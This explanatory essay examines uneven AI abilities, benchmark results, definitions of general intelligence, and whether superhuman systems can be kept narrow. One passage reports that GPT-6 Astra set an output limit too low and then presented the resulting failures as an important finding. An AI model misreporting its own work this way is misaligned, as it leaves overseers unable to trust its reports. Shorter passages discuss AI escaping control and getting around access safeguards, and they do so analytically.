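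One reason a model can fail a test is that the test demands something beyond the ability it is meant to measure. In a study of complicated nested sentences, people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the language models had received none. When another researcher gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better. Another reason is that the model can do too little computation before it must answer. Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before answering, had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. With the same question and the same training, it favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

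The third reason is interference between two processes inside the model. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, can learn a general method while memorised answers still interfere with it. Something similar might explain wrong answers to the car wash question, if a strong association between short distances and walking overrides the fact that the car has to be there. Nobody has tested this directly.

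Defenders could excuse any failure in this way, so Millière and Rathkopf offer a criterion. They call a failure auxiliary if its cause lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. Whether the mistake about the falling "T" is auxiliary therefore depends on which competence we are testing. Misjudging depth is auxiliary if we are testing whether GPT-6 Astra expects unsupported letters to fall straight down. It is not auxiliary if we are testing whether the model can tell what will hit what in a street, because that task requires judging depth, which the model does not do well enough. The example shows a real weakness, but it does not justify concluding that AI has no physical sense.

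Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a success because the machine achieved it in an unfamiliar way. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unknown games as compact logical statements, which few human players would do. This worked on games the model had not seen, so it shows competence at such games even if the method is nothing like human play.

### What the argument refutes

The argument succeeds against one strong sense of "general". If a general system must meet an ordinary human standard at every common task, a single well-tested gap is enough to prove that current models are not general, and Humanity's Sixth Sense provides one. This conclusion does not depend on the doubtful claim about harder and easier tasks.

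The gap is much weaker evidence against generality in the looser everyday sense, in which a general system can do most of what people do. Whether models meet that standard depends on what counts as "most". They do well on a large share of tasks that involve text, code and diagrams, but badly on a large share of manual work.

The gap doesn't refute the general factor, the statistical pattern in which models that do better on one test tend to do better on others. That pattern concerns differences between models, so every model could fail at laundry without weakening it. A failure also can't rule out transfer, because practice at something else might have improved a skill that is still poor.

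The same applies to Chollet's sense of intelligence, the efficiency of learning new skills. A model that can't load a dishwasher today might learn from ten attempts or need ten million. Chollet's claim, quoted by Metz, that AI "does not have general intelligence" relies on this sense. Failed puzzles support the claim only if the model had a fair chance to learn how to solve them.

### The case for each position

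Mitchell's best evidence, in The Yale Review, is that models may answer a question perfectly in one wording and badly in another that means the same to a person. This inconsistency suggests that whatever internal picture of the world a model has is unlike ours.

LeCun and Mitchell argue that no amount of training on language alone can be enough, which would explain why physical tasks are a lasting weak point. But frontier models in 2026 also learn from images and from practice with rewards, so their failures and successes don't test a claim about language alone. Mitchell also holds that having one skill does not predict having similar ones. That view fits comparisons between models and people better than comparisons among models, whose scores on everyday and expert questions tend to rise together.

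She also questions whether a language model is the kind of thing that has intelligence. Some scholars regard these systems as a cultural technology, like a library or the printing press, that gives people access to what others have recorded. On that view, a gap in physical knowledge is like a gap in a library's collection. The comparison works well when a model retrieves facts, but less well when it produces proofs that nobody had written down.

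Morris and colleagues try to describe AI ability as both general and patchy. They treat generality as a floor, a level of ability that a model reaches across all tasks, with spikes of much greater ability above it. A system can then be human-level on average without being human-like. They expect jaggedness to last, though they concede that it might be temporary if a sufficiently advanced system could learn whatever it lacked. Their approach makes the disagreement measurable, but the height of the floor depends on the list of tasks. In November 2026, the floor is close to zero if the list includes loading a washing machine by robot, and far higher if it covers only office work.

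When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that artificial general intelligence was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The model had a near-perfect score on the ARC Prize Foundation's games. MindStudio reports that the foundation called this result a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues had made a fuller case in Nature that February, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argued that general intelligence requires breadth and depth but not perfection, and that it need not resemble the human mind. No person is competent at everything, and we don't deny general intelligence to someone who can't read a map. By this standard, isolated failures on physical puzzles are weak evidence against general intelligence. But the failures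 may not be isolated, since a system that struggles to judge depth in most street scenes has a broader problem than someone who can't read a map.

Mollick (2026) takes a middle position in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which excludes physical tasks and most complete jobs. By that definition, he considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a small light-up keyboard that he could find no public instructions for, then wrote six games for it.

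Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, which covered 35 works. But the first version was joyless and the second was childish, and the model detected neither problem. He says the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. This jaggedness differs from failing to see where a stop sign is, because a weakness in taste or self-criticism could affect almost any task, while poor depth perception affects only tasks that involve space.

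Much of this disagreement is about definitions, which more test results won't settle, but one part is factual. The economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing", whereas Sutskever, quoted by The Yale Review, considers poor generalisation a fundamental problem with no easy fix. If Imas is right, ordinary physical failures should keep disappearing, including ones that developers haven't trained against, whereas if Sutskever is right, fixing one weakness should leave similar ones in place. The gains since April support Imas on how quickly weaknesses are being fixed, but they don't show whether developers had to work on each one separately.

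### Why a silly mistake is no safety guarantee

A system that can't do a child's puzzle might still be able to do something really dangerous. Assuming otherwise is reassuring, but it makes the same mistake as the claim that a general ability would manage easier tasks. If success at one task is weak evidence of how a system will do at an unrelated one, so is failure.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows that a model's expert skills can far exceed its physical ability. In November 2026, it fully succeeded in only 43 of 100 attempts to control a simulated humanoid robot. Yet Anthropic warns that people could misuse its skills to launch wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and restricts what it will do in those areas. The related model Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities. A cyberattack doesn't require spatial judgements such as where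 a stop sign stands, and a person with bad intentions can do the physical work that a model can't.

Morris and colleagues describe another danger, which comes from the unevenness itself. A system with superhuman skill in a narrow area but little common sense might follow its instructions without foreseeing the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the obedient clay giant of Jewish folklore.

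But they also argue that weaknesses can reduce risk. A specialist system that depends on people to fill its gaps is arguably less likely to escape human control than a system with no gaps. Planning a biological attack or a complex computer intrusion takes several skills together, so they advise tracking a system's weakest abilities as well as its strongest. The argument is sound for some weaknesses, such as poor long-term memory or planning, which would hinder almost any complicated scheme, but poor handling of laundry would hinder very few. Evaluators therefore have to identify and test the abilities that a particular kind of harm requires.

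### Exams and whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The projects include architecture, animation, data analysis and product design. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

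The best rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By the time of the Center for AI Safety's later update, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The newer models had more help, including over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. Some of the improvement may have come from these changes. Anthropic has since published higher figures, which can be set beside scores on Humanity's Last Exam:

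| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

GPT-6 Astra scores more than eight points below Claude Fable 5.1 on the exam but does at least as well on the freelance work. Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 by a similar margin on the exam and completes more than twice as many freelance projects. The exam score is therefore a poor guide to how much freelance work a model can do, though the model with the best exam score also did the most.

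Projects can reveal failures that exams miss. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan, a three-dimensional model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that would have impressed a judge who saw nothing else, but its three-dimensional model was malformed and had no surface textures.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI judges make this kind of mistake. It had adjusted an automated judge to match human evaluators on earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly. Checking the work properly requires opening the files in specialist software and inspecting them, which models also do badly.

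Epoch AI tried the same idea on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1% of the time. With a 95% chance for each, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time.

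Some errors were also more serious than the percentage suggests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, so anyone who relied on its report would have been worse off than with no report.

Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the employee standard. The tasks come from a single research organisation, so they may not represent office work in general. Epoch had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

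These results concern the step from passing an exam to doing a job. They don't strengthen the case that AI fails at what children can do, because animation and research design are hard for most adults too. Morris and colleagues suggest that how uneven a model's abilities are affects what happens to workers. A very uneven system would tend to complement people, who would do the parts it can't. A more even one might have little effect until it became cheaper than a person for the whole job, and then replace people quickly.

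### Could a superhuman system be kept to one field?

If AI systems can end up strong in some abilities and weak in others without anyone intending it, developers might deliberately build systems that are superhuman in one field and can do little else. K. Eric Drexler developed an early version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI research naturally produces services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, and that a large enough collection of them, including some that develop new services, could provide everything people want from a superintelligence without relying on a single system that pursues its own goals.

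More recent proposals have different aims. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre recommends that developers avoid combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, because he considers the combination much more dangerous than its parts. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues for specialists on the grounds that they are likely to perform better. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025), Dedhia, Kansal and Jha further trained a general-purpose language model on medical problems built from a database of linked medical facts. This training can make a model better at medicine, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge of other subjects.

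Chess engines and AlphaFold show that narrow superhuman systems are possible. The proofs of 2026 are less encouraging for developers who want to keep systems narrow, because general-purpose models produced them. The unit distance proof used number theory to solve a problem about points in a plane, and a system confined to geometry would have lacked the tools to do this. A developer would lose more by keeping a system narrow if skills in different fields strongly support one another, and researchers have not yet measured how much they do in frontier models.

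Connecting narrow systems can also produce a broad one. If one service writes code, another plans experiments and a third controls a laboratory, a program that passes work between them may be able to do what none of them could do alone. So although Drexler's proposal limits what each system can do, it still requires someone to control how people combine them.

Current safeguards restrict access to abilities rather than removing them. When someone asks Claude Fable 5.2 about a sensitive topic in biology or cybersecurity, software may pass the question to a less capable model. Anthropic lets approved security and life-science teams apply for fuller access, which would be impossible if the models lacked the skills. The restriction works only if the software detects the question and nobody gets around it.

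An accidental gap is an even less dependable safeguard. Nobody designed Claude Fable 5.1 to be bad at controlling robots, and its successor more than doubled its score on RoboDojo Sim. Developers who wanted a lasting gap would have to keep the relevant material out of training and check that the model couldn't infer it from the rest of the training data.

A low score in the forbidden field would not confirm that a model is narrow by design, because the model might have the ability and fail to show it. Testers would need to give it good tools, plenty of time to reason and some training in that field, then measure how quickly it improved. The model would count as narrow if it still did poorly under those conditions, but not if it improved after a few examples.
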